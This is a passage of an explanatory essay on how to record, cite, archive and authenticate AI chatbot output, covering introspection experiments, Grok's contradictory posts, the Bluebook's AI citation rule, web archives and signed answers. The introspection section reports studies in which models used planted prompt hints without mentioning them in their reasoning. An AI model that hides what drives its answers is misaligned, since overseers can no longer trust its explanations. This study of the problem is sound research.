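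A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. To find a pattern that represents dust, for example, Lindsey recorded the activations when Claude Opus 4.1 read "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. In a different conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. During this conversation, Lindsey added the pattern to the model's activations. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identified the right concept.

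Across 50 concepts, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best settings. In 100 control trials with no injection, it never reported one. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3 percent (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), which is still far below 20 percent. The injections also didn't make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes can't explain the result.

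Suppose researchers run 100 trials and inject a concept in half of them. If the model succeeds in 20 percent of the trials with an injection, never gives a false alarm, and answers no whenever it fails, it will answer yes ten times and be right each time. It will answer no 90 times and be wrong in 40 of them. A yes would therefore be good evidence of an injection, but a no would be right only 56 percent of the time.

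In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", the reply stated that the model detected nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey also warns that the vivid details in successful replies may be invented. When the prompt left out the explanation and just asked, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", only 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injection. That question is closer to what an ordinary user might ask.

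Other researchers have since found the ability in models that anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a version of Google's Gemma 3 detected 10.8 percent of injections. When the researchers suppressed the model's trained tendency to refuse requests, it detected 63.8 percent, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3 percent. Training can therefore hide an ability, so a chatbot's statement that it can't observe its own workings is weak evidence too.

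It is less clear how much these tests reveal. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a model nine sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. The model was right 89.6 percent of the time at the best settings, but a simple classifier trained on the activations was right 99.1 percent of the time. Even on an untrained network, the classifier reached 37 percent, compared with 11 percent for guessing. The disturbance leaves a trace that is easy to detect, so a model could pass the test without a broader ability to inspect itself.

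Some tests find almost no evidence that models report changes in their internal states. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a pattern representing pain into models. This changed the models' behaviour, but they hardly ever reported the pattern more often than in matched controls, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points.

Explanations of ordinary answers can also be unreliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in a prompt. The models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning. The survey notes that people also confidently give false reasons for their choices, and it describes as "mixed" the evidence that models have special access to their own states.

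Better introspection would not have helped Grok explain its suspension. The reason lay in a decision at X, which Grok could not have found even with perfect access to its own activations.

### What a transcript must include

The Grok posts are still good evidence of Grok's behaviour. They show that it gave conflicting explanations and wrote both remorseful and defiant statements on request. A writer who uses a transcript this way should record the following.

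| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt and any earlier messages | A requested apology looks spontaneous. Even Techdirt and The Daily Beast quote the January request differently. |
| The complete reply | A short quotation can drop a caveat. Grok's June answer also mentioned that the screenshot might be fake. |
| The product and model version, taken from the service's own display or records | The chatbot may name the right family but not the version. |
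| Settings such as web search and memory, and the system prompt if it is public | A change in hidden instructions, like those of May and July 2025, could explain the reply. |
| The date, time and time zone | International Business Times UK dated the apology 28 December, but its embedded copy of the post is dated 1 January. |
| The number of runs and how the writer chose the example | One of Grok's reasons for its suspension looks like the only one. |
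| The address and a saved copy | Someone deletes the post, and the chatbot calls the screenshots fake. |

An outside test can sometimes help identify the model. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes a method for working out which of 51 models wrote a sequence of whole numbers. It was right for 701 of 756 single answers, or 93 percent. Closely related models remain hard to tell apart, and the method mistook Gemini 3.7 Flash for Gemini 3.8 Flash 57 percent of the time. The version shown on the screen is still worth recording, especially because companies retire models and later readers may be unable to repeat the test.

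Lindsey's paper is a good example of this kind of record. In it, Lindsey includes the prompt, the temperature and the number of control trials, and warns that the first examples are "intentionally cherry-picked". *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how models guess when a question is unclear, goes further by releasing every prompt and output, along with the labels two people gave them.

One complete exchange can show that a reply is possible, and many runs can show how often it occurs. Showing what caused it requires a comparison in which only the suspected cause changes. The two January prompts come close to that, since they concerned the same image but asked for opposite attitudes.

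Reporters could not have established from a transcript of Grok, even a complete one, that xAI had apologised. They needed a statement from xAI, which replied to Reuters with "Legacy Media Lies".

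## A rule for citing AI output: the Bluebook's Rule 18.3

Since May 2025, American lawyers have had a standard format for citing a chatbot transcript. It appears in the 22nd edition of *The Bluebook*, which University of Cincinnati Libraries' *Bluebook Citation 101* describes as generally the default manual for legal citation. Editors of the student-run law reviews at Columbia, Harvard, Pennsylvania and Yale compile the manual. Law schools teach it, law journals follow it, and some courts require it.

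The new Rule 18.3 is in the Bluebook's rules for scholars. The rules for practising lawyers don't cover AI, but lawyers may fill such gaps from the scholars' rules. A lawyer who cites an AI answer in a court brief would therefore use the same format as a professor writing an article.

### What the rule requires

Georgetown Law Writing Center's *Bluebook Rule 18* (2026), a handout for students, sets out the three parts of the rule.

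- **Large language models.** The writer gives the name of the person who wrote the prompt, the model, the exact prompt in quotation marks, the date, and the place where a copy of the output is on file. The copy must be a screenshot saved as a PDF.
- **Search results.** The writer gives the search engine, the exact query, the number of results if the service shows it, the date, any filters and the location of the PDF.
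- **AI-generated content.** The examples here are pictures. The writer follows the ordinary rule for that kind of material and adds that AI generated it, and with which model.

For an ordinary web page, the new edition requires a link to an archived copy or a PDF on file. Hickman, at Brigham Young University's law school, tells students that a link alone is not enough for AI output.

Suppose a law professor called Ana Ruiz asks a chatbot how many people a reservoir supplies, and cites the answer in an article. Her footnote would look like this:

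Ana Ruiz, OpenAI GPT-5, "How many people does Alder Reservoir supply?" (Nov. 3, 2025) (on file with the Yale Law Journal).

| Element | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz | Ask her about the rest of the conversation |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | Repeat the question on the same model, if it is still available |
| The prompt | See whether the question was leading, and ask it again |
| Nov. 3, 2025 | Find out whether the company has changed the model since |
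| On file with the Yale Law Journal | Request the saved answer |

The footnote doesn't include the answer. A reader who wants to know whether GPT-5 gave 40,000 or 60,000 has to get the PDF from the journal, and still has to check with the water company to find out which figure is right. The footnote also leaves out whether web search was on, what Ruiz had typed earlier and how many times she asked.

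### The case for the rule

Craighead, the lead editor of the 22nd edition, defends the rule in *The Bluebook: An Insider's Perspective* (2026) on the grounds that some scholars will need to cite AI output and need a way to do it. The rule is not a judgement on whether they should use AI. Craighead also argues that a shared convention is useful even when the choice is arbitrary. For example, it doesn't matter whether book titles are in italics or small capitals, as long as everyone does the same.

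The details that Rule 18.3 requires have a practical use. If Charles Ranson had followed the rule when he checked his figures with Copilot, the court in *Weber* would have had his prompt and Copilot's answer. Judge Newsom printed both in *Snell* but left out the date and the version of ChatGPT, which the rule also requires.

### Testing the criticisms

Susan Tanner, a law professor at the University of Louisville, called the rule "bonkers" because it treats AI as an authority rather than as a research tool, according to the ABA Journal's *Latest 'Bluebook' has 'bonkers' rule on citing to artificial intelligence*. She argued that in 99 percent of cases, writers should cite the verified sources that AI helped them find. Jayne Woods of the University of Missouri made a similar objection in a post republished by LexBlog. When she asked ChatGPT for the dates of her past conversations with it,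 it gave dates she knew were wrong.

Craighead's defence partly answers this, because citing a source doesn't mean vouching for it. Historians cite propaganda to show what a government told people. But the citation format doesn't show whether a writer is citing an AI answer as evidence that its content is true or as evidence of how the model behaves, and the Bluebook's examples seem to include both. One cites Gemini's answer to "Who would make a better Supreme Court Justice: Beyoncé or Taylor Swift?", which is evidence of little besides Gemini's behaviour. Another cites GPT 3.5 on "Constitutional Confiscatory Takings", which looks like legal research. For the rare cases where citing AI output is suitable, Tanner proposes adding "not cited for accuracy of content" to the footnote, which would fit easily into the existing rule.

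The examples also assume short prompts. In *Yikes! The Bluebook's Generative AI Rule Is Flawed*, the law professor Jessica Gunder describes a lawyer who uploads a motion and some sample responses, asks for a draft, and then corrects it over several rounds. The last prompt might be a request to capitalise the word "Court". Quoting only that prompt would be useless, but it would be impractical to quote them all. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI called it "absurd" to put a prompt several paragraphs long in a citation.

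This objection is strong when AI helps to write a document, but weaker when someone cites an answer as evidence. Newsom's question about "physically restrained" fits in a footnote. When earlier messages matter, as they did with Grok's apology, the footnote could summarise them and the PDF could contain the whole conversation. The rule doesn't provide for this, since it requires only a screenshot of the output.

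Woods also wonders what happens to the saved file if the conversation continues. That seems a minor problem, because the file still shows what the chatbot had written by that date, and the writer needs a new one only to cite a later part of the conversation.

The critics pay less attention to who holds the file. "On file with" a journal means that a reader must write to the editors, who may not reply. Law reviews have long accepted this for unpublished material, and Craighead's own article cites an email "on file with author". A private letter may have to stay private, but most AI answers worth citing could be published in full. Tanner's alternative citation would leave the file with the author, who has more reason than a journal to get rid of an embarrassing transcript. It would be better to follow Woods's suggestion and print the output in an appendix or, in a court case, file it as an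 exhibit. A copy in a public web archive would also let readers see it without asking anyone.

Gunder doubts that lawyers have the technical skills to comply with the rule. She cites a study in which more than 85 percent of lawyers and staff could convert a document to PDF, but fewer than 5 percent could make one with working links and bookmarks. The rule requires only a plain PDF, so these figures mostly suggest that lawyers can comply. The low figure for working links is more worrying for a reader who wants to check whether the cited sources support the answer. Links in a screenshot don't work, and some of the addresses may not be visible.

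Gunder mainly complains that the rule explains how to cite AI but not when. She accepts that when to cite is outside the scope of a citation manual, which is the obvious defence of the rule. *The Bluebook's New AI Citation Rule Misses the Mark*, a post on the University of Wisconsin law library's WisBlawg, repeats the complaint and describes the possible effect on lawyers' ethical duties as the most troubling part.

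The danger comes from combining the rule with other requirements. Florida's appellate rules require citations in the form prescribed by the latest Bluebook, and some judges elsewhere order lawyers to disclose any use of AI. A judge might conclude that a lawyer who drafted a brief with AI must cite the AI output under Rule 18.3, including the prompts. Those prompts could reveal how a client described their pain, or which witness the lawyer distrusts. Gunder presents this as a possibility and gives no example of a judge who has read the rule this way. Ziff (2026), in *Ziff on Baude on The Bluebook*, points out that the book itself has "no enforcement power", but a court that adopts it can enforce it. Adding a sentence that limits the rule to AI output cited as evidence would remove most of the risk.

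### Drafting errors and the lack of a revision

Some criticisms of the rule have no good answer. O'Keefe noticed that the example about takings has a title where the prompt should be, which breaks the rule it illustrates. The examples are also inconsistent about naming the company that made the model. He also asked how "large language models" differ from "AI-generated content", since the models produce that content.

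Answers from AI search engines are hard to classify under Rule 18.3 because they could fit either its format for language models or its format for search results. FindLaw treats Perplexity as a language model, and its sample citation for a Perplexity answer names both Perplexity and the Claude model behind it. A Google AI Overview might equally count as a search result, but the search-result format has a place for the number of results and none for the model.

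Craighead's account of how the Bluebook was edited makes such errors less surprising. About eight students from the four journals control the book. Two journals handed in much of their work late and one didn't hand in some of its work, so Craighead made some changes alone. Craighead doesn't connect these problems with Rule 18.3 in particular.

The rule does not seem to have changed in 2026. The Georgetown handout has a 2026 copyright date and lists the original requirements, though it was last revised in 2025. LawSites asked the Bluebook's editors about the criticism but had received no reply when it published its article. New editions come out every five years, so the next is due around 2030. Small corrections could come sooner, because The Bluebook's *Twenty-Second Edition Information* allows errors to be fixed online before the next printing.

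### What the other style guides want

The main style guides outside law rely more on links to shared conversations.

| Guide | Where the prompt goes | Where a reader finds the answer | If there is no public link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluebook | In the citation, in full | A PDF on file | The same PDF |
| APA | In the text, if useful | A public link to the chat | Cite the tool itself |
| MLA | In the citation | A stable public link, if possible | Link to the tool's general page |
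| Chicago | In the text or the note | A public link | Cite in the text or a note, not the bibliography |

The APA row follows Trinity University (2025). St. Charles Community College's *MLA AI* explains that the Modern Language Association revised its advice in August 2025 to prefer a stable, shareable address. According to Okanagan College, *The Chicago Manual of Style* treats AI conversations much like personal communications and lets writers summarise a series of prompts. Such summaries would solve much of the Bluebook's problem with long conversations. The Chicago Manual of Style's *Citation, Documentation of Sources* adds that writers should say if they have edited the AI's text.

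The fallback options give a reader very little to check. For example, TCU's *Generative AI References in MLA Style* (2026) has a model citation for an answer about Shelley's poem "Ozymandias", but its link opens ChatGPT's general page, where a reader can't see the answer.

A chatbot can get its own version wrong, so the version the service displays is a safer source for identifying the model. Yet Pitt Community College suggests that students may be able to find out a chatbot's version by asking it.

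### How a shared link works

A chatbot service gives each conversation its own web address, but Massey University's *AI platforms* warns that other people generally can't open it. To let others read the conversation, the user has to share it, which creates a separate page that anyone with the link can open. That page usually contains a copy of the conversation up to the point when it was shared.

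The AI company hosts this page and can take it down. The user who created the link can usually delete it too, so a writer could remove the evidence after a critic starts asking questions. Companies also set, and can change, their own rules for what happens to shared pages when an account closes, so a writer can't be sure the link will still work after that.

Woods's original post criticizing the Bluebook went offline when the blogging platform TypePad closed. People can still read it because LexBlog republished it, and Gunder's footnote links to an archived copy.

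The Bluebook's editors had good reason not to accept a link alone, because a PDF can survive the closure of both the account and the AI company. But any reader can open a shared page, and it is harder to fake than a screenshot because it comes from the company's own site. A careful writer would therefore provide both the PDF and the link.

### Disclosing help and citing support

A Rule 18.3 footnote at the end of a paragraph could mean that GPT-5 drafted the paragraph or that GPT-5 is the source of the paragraph's claims. Washington State Bar News' *Citing GenAI* (2024), published a year before the rule appeared, separated the question of whether to tell readers that AI helped with the writing from the question of how to cite AI output.

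Writers can disclose that they used AI without citing it. The Wisconsin post ends by disclosing that its author used Claude to help develop it. Woods offers lawyers a similar statement, which adds that the author has verified all the information. Neither statement includes a prompt, and readers don't need one, because the author takes responsibility for the text and can cite ordinary sources for its claims. For some uses, even disclosure may be unnecessary. Augusta University, summarising APA's advice, tells students they need not cite AI built into common software such as Grammarly or Microsoft Word, though an instructor may want more.

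Checking AI output is a separate duty from citing it. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that a federal appeals court now requires a person to review every court filing that uses AI. A footnote giving the prompt would not show that anyone had reviewed the filing.

If a writer offers an AI answer as support, disclosing its origin isn't enough. TCU's sample essay sentence begins "According to OpenAI's ChatGPT" and explains what the ruined statue in "Ozymandias" symbolises. The attribution discloses the use of ChatGPT but gives the reader no reason to accept the interpretation, and lines from the poem would be better evidence for it.

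Even Gunder's article has a footnote with this problem. She cites the Washington bar article to support her statement that the same prompt doesn't produce identical output. Her footnote shows that the bar article relied on ChatGPT's answer to "do you always provide an identical response for an identical prompt?" Gunder's statement is correct, but the citation gives only the question, and ChatGPT is an unreliable source on how it works. Two different answers to one prompt would have been better evidence.

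## Web archives and the publishers who block them

When a writer or a journal holds the only copy of a source, readers have to ask for it and trust what they get. A web archive stores dated copies of web pages, called captures, that anyone can usually open. AI companies rewrite their own policy pages and news sites take down old articles, so people who write about AI need captures of these as well as of chatbot answers.

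### Saving a page with Perma.cc

Perma.cc saves a page when somebody cites it. Perma.cc's *Perma Records & Links*, part of its user guide, describes the steps.

1. The writer logs in and pastes in the address of the page.
2. Perma.cc visits the address and stores the page in two forms, a screenshot and an archive file that lets readers scroll through the page much as if it were live.
3. The writer looks at the result. If the capture failed, the writer can try again or upload a PDF or image instead.
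4. The writer has 24 hours to delete the record. After that it is permanent.
5. Perma.cc supplies a short new address, which the writer puts in square brackets after the original one.

A reader who opens the short address sees the saved page and a link to the live one, so any changes are easy to find. This would have helped readers check the figure Justice Breyer took from a page whose owner updates it without dating the changes.

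The 24-hour limit stops a writer from destroying a source after a critic asks about it, but the writer can still hide the record from other readers by making it private.

Libraries keep Perma.cc's copies in their permanent collections. Perma.cc's *FAQ* says that nobody can guarantee the copies will last forever, but that the university libraries behind the service have existed for centuries and that it has a plan for saving the data if it closes. Academics and courts can use Perma.cc for free. Others get ten free links and then have to pay, which may put off a blogger who cites many sources.

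Perma.cc saves the page at a given address but not the pages it links to. According to Perma.cc, its capture software records how it made the copy and avoids altering the page, even if the saved version works less smoothly as a result.

### The Wayback Machine

Most captures in the Wayback Machine come from crawlers, programs that find and fetch web pages automatically. The Internet Archive has run crawlers since 1996 and now holds more than a trillion captures. It also watches for new links in Wikipedia edits and news databases, according to its *Introducing Vanishing Culture*.

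The crawler requests a page, stores what the server sends back and records the time, which becomes part of the capture's address as a 14-digit number. For example, 20261103140500 means 3 November 2026 at 14:05:00 Universal Time. A writer should cite this longer address because the original one opens the current version of the page.

Anyone can also capture a page immediately with a free tool called Save Page Now. Readers can look up all the captures of an address by date, even if the writer never mentioned an archive. Perma.cc doesn't offer its records to search engines, so a reader needs the link from the citation.

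A capture contains what the server sent to the archive, which may differ from what the writer saw. In an archived copy of a tweet by Michael Flynn, the former US national security adviser, the message is in English but Twitter's labels for the date and retweets are in Russian. The tweet was real, but someone who saw only the capture might reasonably have wondered whether it was.

### The Ninth Circuit's own archive

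Some courts save their own copies of the web pages they cite. Librarians at the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, have saved the web pages cited in its opinions as PDFs since 2008. The Ninth Circuit's *Court of Appeals Moves to Preserve Citations to Online Resources* (2015) reports that the librarians had found 643 opinions with web links by the end of 2015, about 80 a year. Each opinion had between one and 30 links.

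The files were on the Ninth Circuit's website, but few researchers knew about them. In January 2016, the court began adding them to the official record of each case, as two other federal appeals courts already did. Readers can open that record through PACER, the federal courts' document service, which usually charges a fee. In Free Government Information's *9th Circuit Court cares about citation rot!*, a librarian wondered whether the public would now have to use PACER to see the files. Readers do seem to need it for newer cases, because the free archive described in the Ninth Circuit's *Guides and Resources* still covers only 2008 to 2015.

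The free archive lacks public copies of some cited links. In the Ninth Circuit list for late 2013 to 2015, cases with names from A to O cite about 196 links. The librarians marked four as videos they couldn't capture and five, all Oxford English Dictionary entries, as unavailable to the public. About 5 percent of these links therefore have no public copy, and some of the other files may be incomplete.

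The gaps can include important evidence. One of the four videos was the subject of *Lenz v. Universal Music*. It was a mother's recording of her toddler dancing to a Prince song, and Universal had asked YouTube to remove it. The court had decided not to keep video and audio files, partly because they take up so much storage.

### How much gets archived

The Wayback Machine had at least one capture of 72 percent of the 5.4 million web addresses from Pew that Sawood Alam checked for the Internet Archive. Its coverage of old pages was worse. Of every 100 general web pages that Pew sampled from 2013, 38 were dead, and the archive had copies of only about 15 of those. The archive had nearly all the dead pages from the last three years of the sample, but mainly because it had imported recent data from Common Crawl, the public collection from which Pew drew its sample.

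Alam found captures for 96 percent of the links in the New York Times's 2013 articles. The share is probably lower for news links in general, because Alam collected the links from Times pages that were already in the archive, and the archive is more likely to have a page if it also has one that links to that page.

The Internet Archive misreports Alam's result on its help page, where it states that it has saved roughly 15 percent of vanished pages. That figure is a share of all the 2013 pages, including those still online. The archive had copies of about 39 percent of the vanished ones (15/38). The mistake makes the Wayback Machine look less useful than it is, and a reader who followed the citation could catch it.

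Alam counted a page as archived if the Wayback Machine had a capture from any date, without checking the content. A capture from 2015 may not show what a writer saw in 2019. A capture may also show only an error message. According to *Archiving sites protected by Cloudflare*, a help page from Archive-It, the Internet Archive's service for libraries, Cloudflare's protection against automated traffic sometimes blocks archive crawlers, and the capture can then show a Cloudflare error instead of the page.

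Even a capture that looks right is often incomplete. A page's images and other parts are separate files, which a crawler may miss or collect on another day. In the 2015 paper *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented*, Scott Ainsworth, Michael Nelson and Herbert Van de Sompel found that at most 17.9 percent of the captures they examined were complete and combined only parts that had existed together. This matters more for a chart or a photograph than for a quotation, which needs only the main text.

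### What OpenAI's policy used to say

Captures are especially useful when a company edits a policy that people have argued about. On 10 January 2024, OpenAI rewrote its usage policies, the rules for what customers may do with its models. The old version banned activities with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version still prohibited using the service to develop or use weapons, but no longer mentioned "military and warfare".

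OpenAI said it rewrote the policy to make it clearer, and did not announce that deletion. Sam Biddle reported the deletion in The Intercept two days later and linked to a Wayback Machine capture from 9 January.

Suppose someone wrote in 2023 that OpenAI prohibited military use of its models, and cited the policy page. A reader who opened the link in February 2024 would have found rules about weapons but no general ban on military use, and might have concluded that the writer had exaggerated. The capture shows that the claim was right when it was written but out of date by February.

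Two captures can also show roughly when a page changed. If a capture from March has a sentence and one from July doesn't, the company removed the sentence between those dates. More frequent captures narrow the range of possible dates.

The captures could not show why OpenAI removed the words or whether it had enforced the old ban. A spokesperson told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. Critics suspected that it wanted military customers, and within days an OpenAI executive said that the company was working with the US Defense Department on cybersecurity tools. That statement supports the critics' view more than the edit alone does, but it doesn't prove that the work prompted the edit.

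### Why publishers began blocking the Archive

In August 2025, Reddit announced that it would let the Internet Archive capture only its home page. Reddit said it had caught AI companies taking its data from the Archive's Wayback Machine, according to The Verge, as quoted in Willison (2025). The New York Times blocked the Archive in late 2025, and other news publishers also restricted it.

Many publishers ask archive crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a public file of instructions for crawlers. A crawler can ignore the request, so some publishers also refuse the connection. The Guardian lets the Internet Archive's crawler in but has had its articles filtered out of the Wayback Machine's interface, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). Its home pages and topic pages remain visible, as Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet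 Archive* explains.

In January 2026, the journalism site Nieman Lab counted 241 news sites that used robots.txt to disallow at least one crawler associated with the Internet Archive. The sites were in nine countries, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*. Deck and Tameez (2026) reported in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* that by May the count was 382 sites in ten countries, including 342 local news sites.

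The increase of 141 sites may overstate how quickly blocking spread. For the May count, Deck and Tameez added crawler names they had not looked for in January and checked sites outside the database they started with. Some of the 141 may therefore have already been blocking the Archive in January.

There were also far fewer separate decisions to block the archive than there were sites. About 80 percent of the January sites, or roughly 193, belonged to one company, USA Today Co. McClatchy, Advance Local and two companies owned by the hedge fund Alden Global Capital have since started blocking the archive too. For a reader looking for an old local story, though, the effect is the same however many people made the decision.

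Some of the blocks may not keep the Wayback Machine out. In a separate count reported by WIRED, Originality AI, a company that detects AI-written text, found 23 major news sites that block a crawler called ia_archiverbot. Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, told Deck and Tameez that it doesn't use that crawler. Their own count includes another crawler name that Graham says the Wayback Machine doesn't use. They included it because publishers block it thinking that the Wayback Machine does use it. These counts are good evidence of what publishers want, but not of how many pages the Archive has lost.

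### The publishers' case and the Archive's reply

Publishers want AI companies to pay for their articles. In July 2025, more than 60 of Alden's daily newspapers ran an editorial calling for AI companies to get permission and pay fairly. Alden's newspaper companies and the New York Times are also suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright. To these publishers, blocking AI crawlers achieves little if AI companies can copy the same articles from an archive without paying. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, called the Wayback Machine "an amazing resource" but warned that whatever goes into it will reach the big AI companies and many smaller ones.

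Robert Hahn, who handles licensing at the Guardian, was most worried about the Archive's API, which lets other programs request data in bulk. He called it "an obvious place to plug their own machines into and suck out the IP", according to *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*. He considered the Wayback Machine itself "less risky" because its contents are less neatly organised.

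Graham called the publishers' concerns "understandable, but unfounded" in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). The Archive limits how quickly visitors can download pages, filters requests and watches for new patterns of scraping (bulk copying by machine). Its terms allow people to use the collections only for scholarship and research. Graham conceded that "systems can always be improved" and said the Archive was working with publishers on technical solutions.

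No news publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine, and Deck has explained that many publishers acted out of fear rather than on direct evidence. The Internet Archive cites this explanation to argue that the publishers' concerns are unfounded. That conclusion is too strong, because the lack of evidence that AI companies have taken articles this way doesn't show that they can't.

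There is also some evidence that AI companies have used archived pages. Reddit said it had caught them doing so, though it sells its data to AI companies and so has a commercial reason to block other ways of getting it. In 2023, a Washington Post analysis found pages from the Wayback Machine in C4, a collection of web text that Google and Meta used to train language models. Archived text can therefore end up in a model without anyone at the AI company visiting the Archive. But there seems to be no public proof that an AI company used the Archive to get round a newspaper's block, which is what the publishers fear.

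Blocking the Archive can harm journalists who rely on it. B.J. Mendelson edits a newsletter in a part of New York State that has lost many of its newspapers, and relies on archived stories from the ones that closed. Mendelson described this in a petition that more than 200 journalists signed. Publishers benefit from the Archive too. Graham recalled a senior researcher at the New York Times saying that the Wayback Machine had material the newspaper could no longer find in its own archives.

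Publishers could preserve their own articles, but an archive they control is weaker evidence in a dispute about whether they changed a story. The Internet Archive is helping some publishers do this preservation through a programme that aims to train 300 newsrooms by the end of 2027, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026).

Perma.cc's rules offer a possible compromise. If a site's robots.txt file specifically excludes Perma.cc, the service still saves the page but makes the record private, visible only to the writer's account and the organisation and library responsible for it. A librarian could then confirm a quotation without putting the article online for AI companies to copy. A similar rule at the Internet Archive would preserve the record, but readers could no longer check it themselves.

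The two sides do not seem to have reached an agreement. Graham told Nieman Lab in May that the Archive was talking to many publishers, but its help page, last updated on 26 June, still described the blocking as a problem.

### What an archive can do for an AI answer

An archive can capture an AI answer if the user has shared it on a public page. In August 2025, 404 Media reported that people could read more than 130,000 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other chatbots on the Internet Archive's site. A critic could cite such a capture even after the user or the company took down the original. Many of these users probably didn't expect a permanent public copy, so a writer should check a conversation for private details before asking an archive to save it.

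A crawler can't open a chatbot conversation that requires the user's login, so it gets the login page instead. The writer can save the conversation as a PDF and upload it to Perma.cc, which gives the file a permanent address. But because Perma.cc did not fetch the text from the chatbot itself, the upload can't show whether the writer edited the answer first.

AI summaries in search results are harder to save. If a writer gives an archive the address of a results page, the archive runs the search again from its own computers, and the summary may be different or missing. The writer should compare the capture with the original answer before citing it, and keep a screenshot of the original if they differ.

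Whatever the format, the writer also has to save each linked page. An answer with six links needs seven captures for a reader to check both what the AI system wrote and whether its sources support it.

An archived copy of Grok's deleted reply about Epstein would have let readers confirm that the screenshots were genuine, but it wouldn't have shown why Grok answered as if it were Musk, because the page didn't display Grok's hidden instructions.

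## Signed records and repeatable models

An upload to Perma.cc shows what a writer saved, but the writer could have edited the conversation first. If AI companies signed their answers, readers could detect the edit. Another remedy is to make answers repeatable, so readers can get the same text without relying on the writer's copy. Parts of both remedies already exist.

### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

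A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters however long the file is. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

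A digital signature shows who vouched for a file. The signer has two linked keys, which are long numbers, and publishes one while keeping the other private. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone can use the public key to check the signature, but not to make a new one.

A trusted timestamp is an outside service's signature on a file's hash and the current time. It shows that the file existed by that time. The service receives only the hash, so it doesn't learn what the file contains.

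### Following one answer

Ana Ruiz, the invented law professor from the Bluebook example, asks a chatbot how many people Alder Reservoir supplies. It answers 40,000. With signing, the answer would reach her readers like this:

1. The AI company puts the prompt, the answer, the model version and the time into one record.
2. The company computes the record's hash and signs it with its private key.
3. A timestamp service signs the same hash, using its own clock.
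4. Ruiz publishes the record with both signatures.
5. A reader computes the hash of the published record and checks the signatures with the two public keys.

If Ruiz changed 40,000 to 60,000 before publishing, the hash would change and the check would fail. The reader would not have to trust her or ask a journal for a PDF.

Ruiz can't achieve this by hashing the file herself. If she edits the answer before computing the hash, the hash will match the edited file. A trusted timestamp shows only that the edited file existed at that time. Her hash therefore proves that the file hasn't changed since she hashed it, but not that the text came from a chatbot. That still helps if a critic accuses her of altering the transcript after publication.

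Researchers ran into this limit in *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of how language models turn written theories into software. They had a commercial service timestamp the hashes of their files and anchored most of their timestamp proofs in Bitcoin's public ledger. They still conceded that a dishonest researcher could have made extra requests to the model and hidden them, partly because the AI company does not publicly sign its responses. Even with signed responses, readers would need the company's own count of the requests, because a researcher could collect ten signed answers and publish only one.

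### Who signs answers now

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a way to add signatures to the services that software developers use to reach language models. Guan built a prototype and tested it on one computer, with a simple program standing in for the language model. Checking an ordinary signed answer took about half a millisecond, so computing time probably isn't what keeps companies from signing.

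Guan claims only that these signatures would show that the company vouched for a particular answer to a particular prompt. They would not show which model produced the answer or whether there were hidden instructions, and a signed answer could still be false.

Readers may not know which model produced an answer. Guan cites an audit that found 17 unofficial services that appeared in 187 research papers and claimed to offer well-known companies' models. Almost 46 percent of the connections the auditors tested failed a check of the model's identity. A dishonest service could sign its answers too, so a reader has to decide whose signature to trust.

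Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, goes further, proposing a signed receipt with a hash of the model as well as hashes of the request and response. The software would sign it inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer meant to keep out even the machine's operator. Tsyrulnikov acknowledges that the hashes don't prove the model produced that response to that request. AIR is only a draft for the body that develops internet standards, and it expires on 6 January 2027.

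The company NEAR AI already offers something similar. It runs openly available models in secure hardware and gives users signed proofs that they can check. According to Playbooks, a key inside the hardware signs each chat response. In a later announcement, NEAR AI acknowledged the weakness of an operator vouching for itself and said it had brought in Intel to verify the hardware independently.

Anthropic and Google also sign some output, but for a different purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes signatures on their models' reasoning, which let the companies' servers recognise that text when a developer sends it back. Outsiders can't use these signatures to check where an answer came from.

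A model's output may be identifiable even when the company hasn't signed it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows that the probabilities a model computes follow a geometric pattern that is hard to imitate. If the law made companies give this pattern to a trusted third party, that party could help settle a dispute over whether a model wrote a harmful answer. But checking for the pattern requires the probabilities, and a chatbot normally shows only the words.

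### Content records for plain text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for signed records called Content Credentials, which describe where a file came from and how people changed it. Photo and video files can store these records, but attaching one to plain text is harder because someone who copies a sentence from a chatbot usually copies only the characters.

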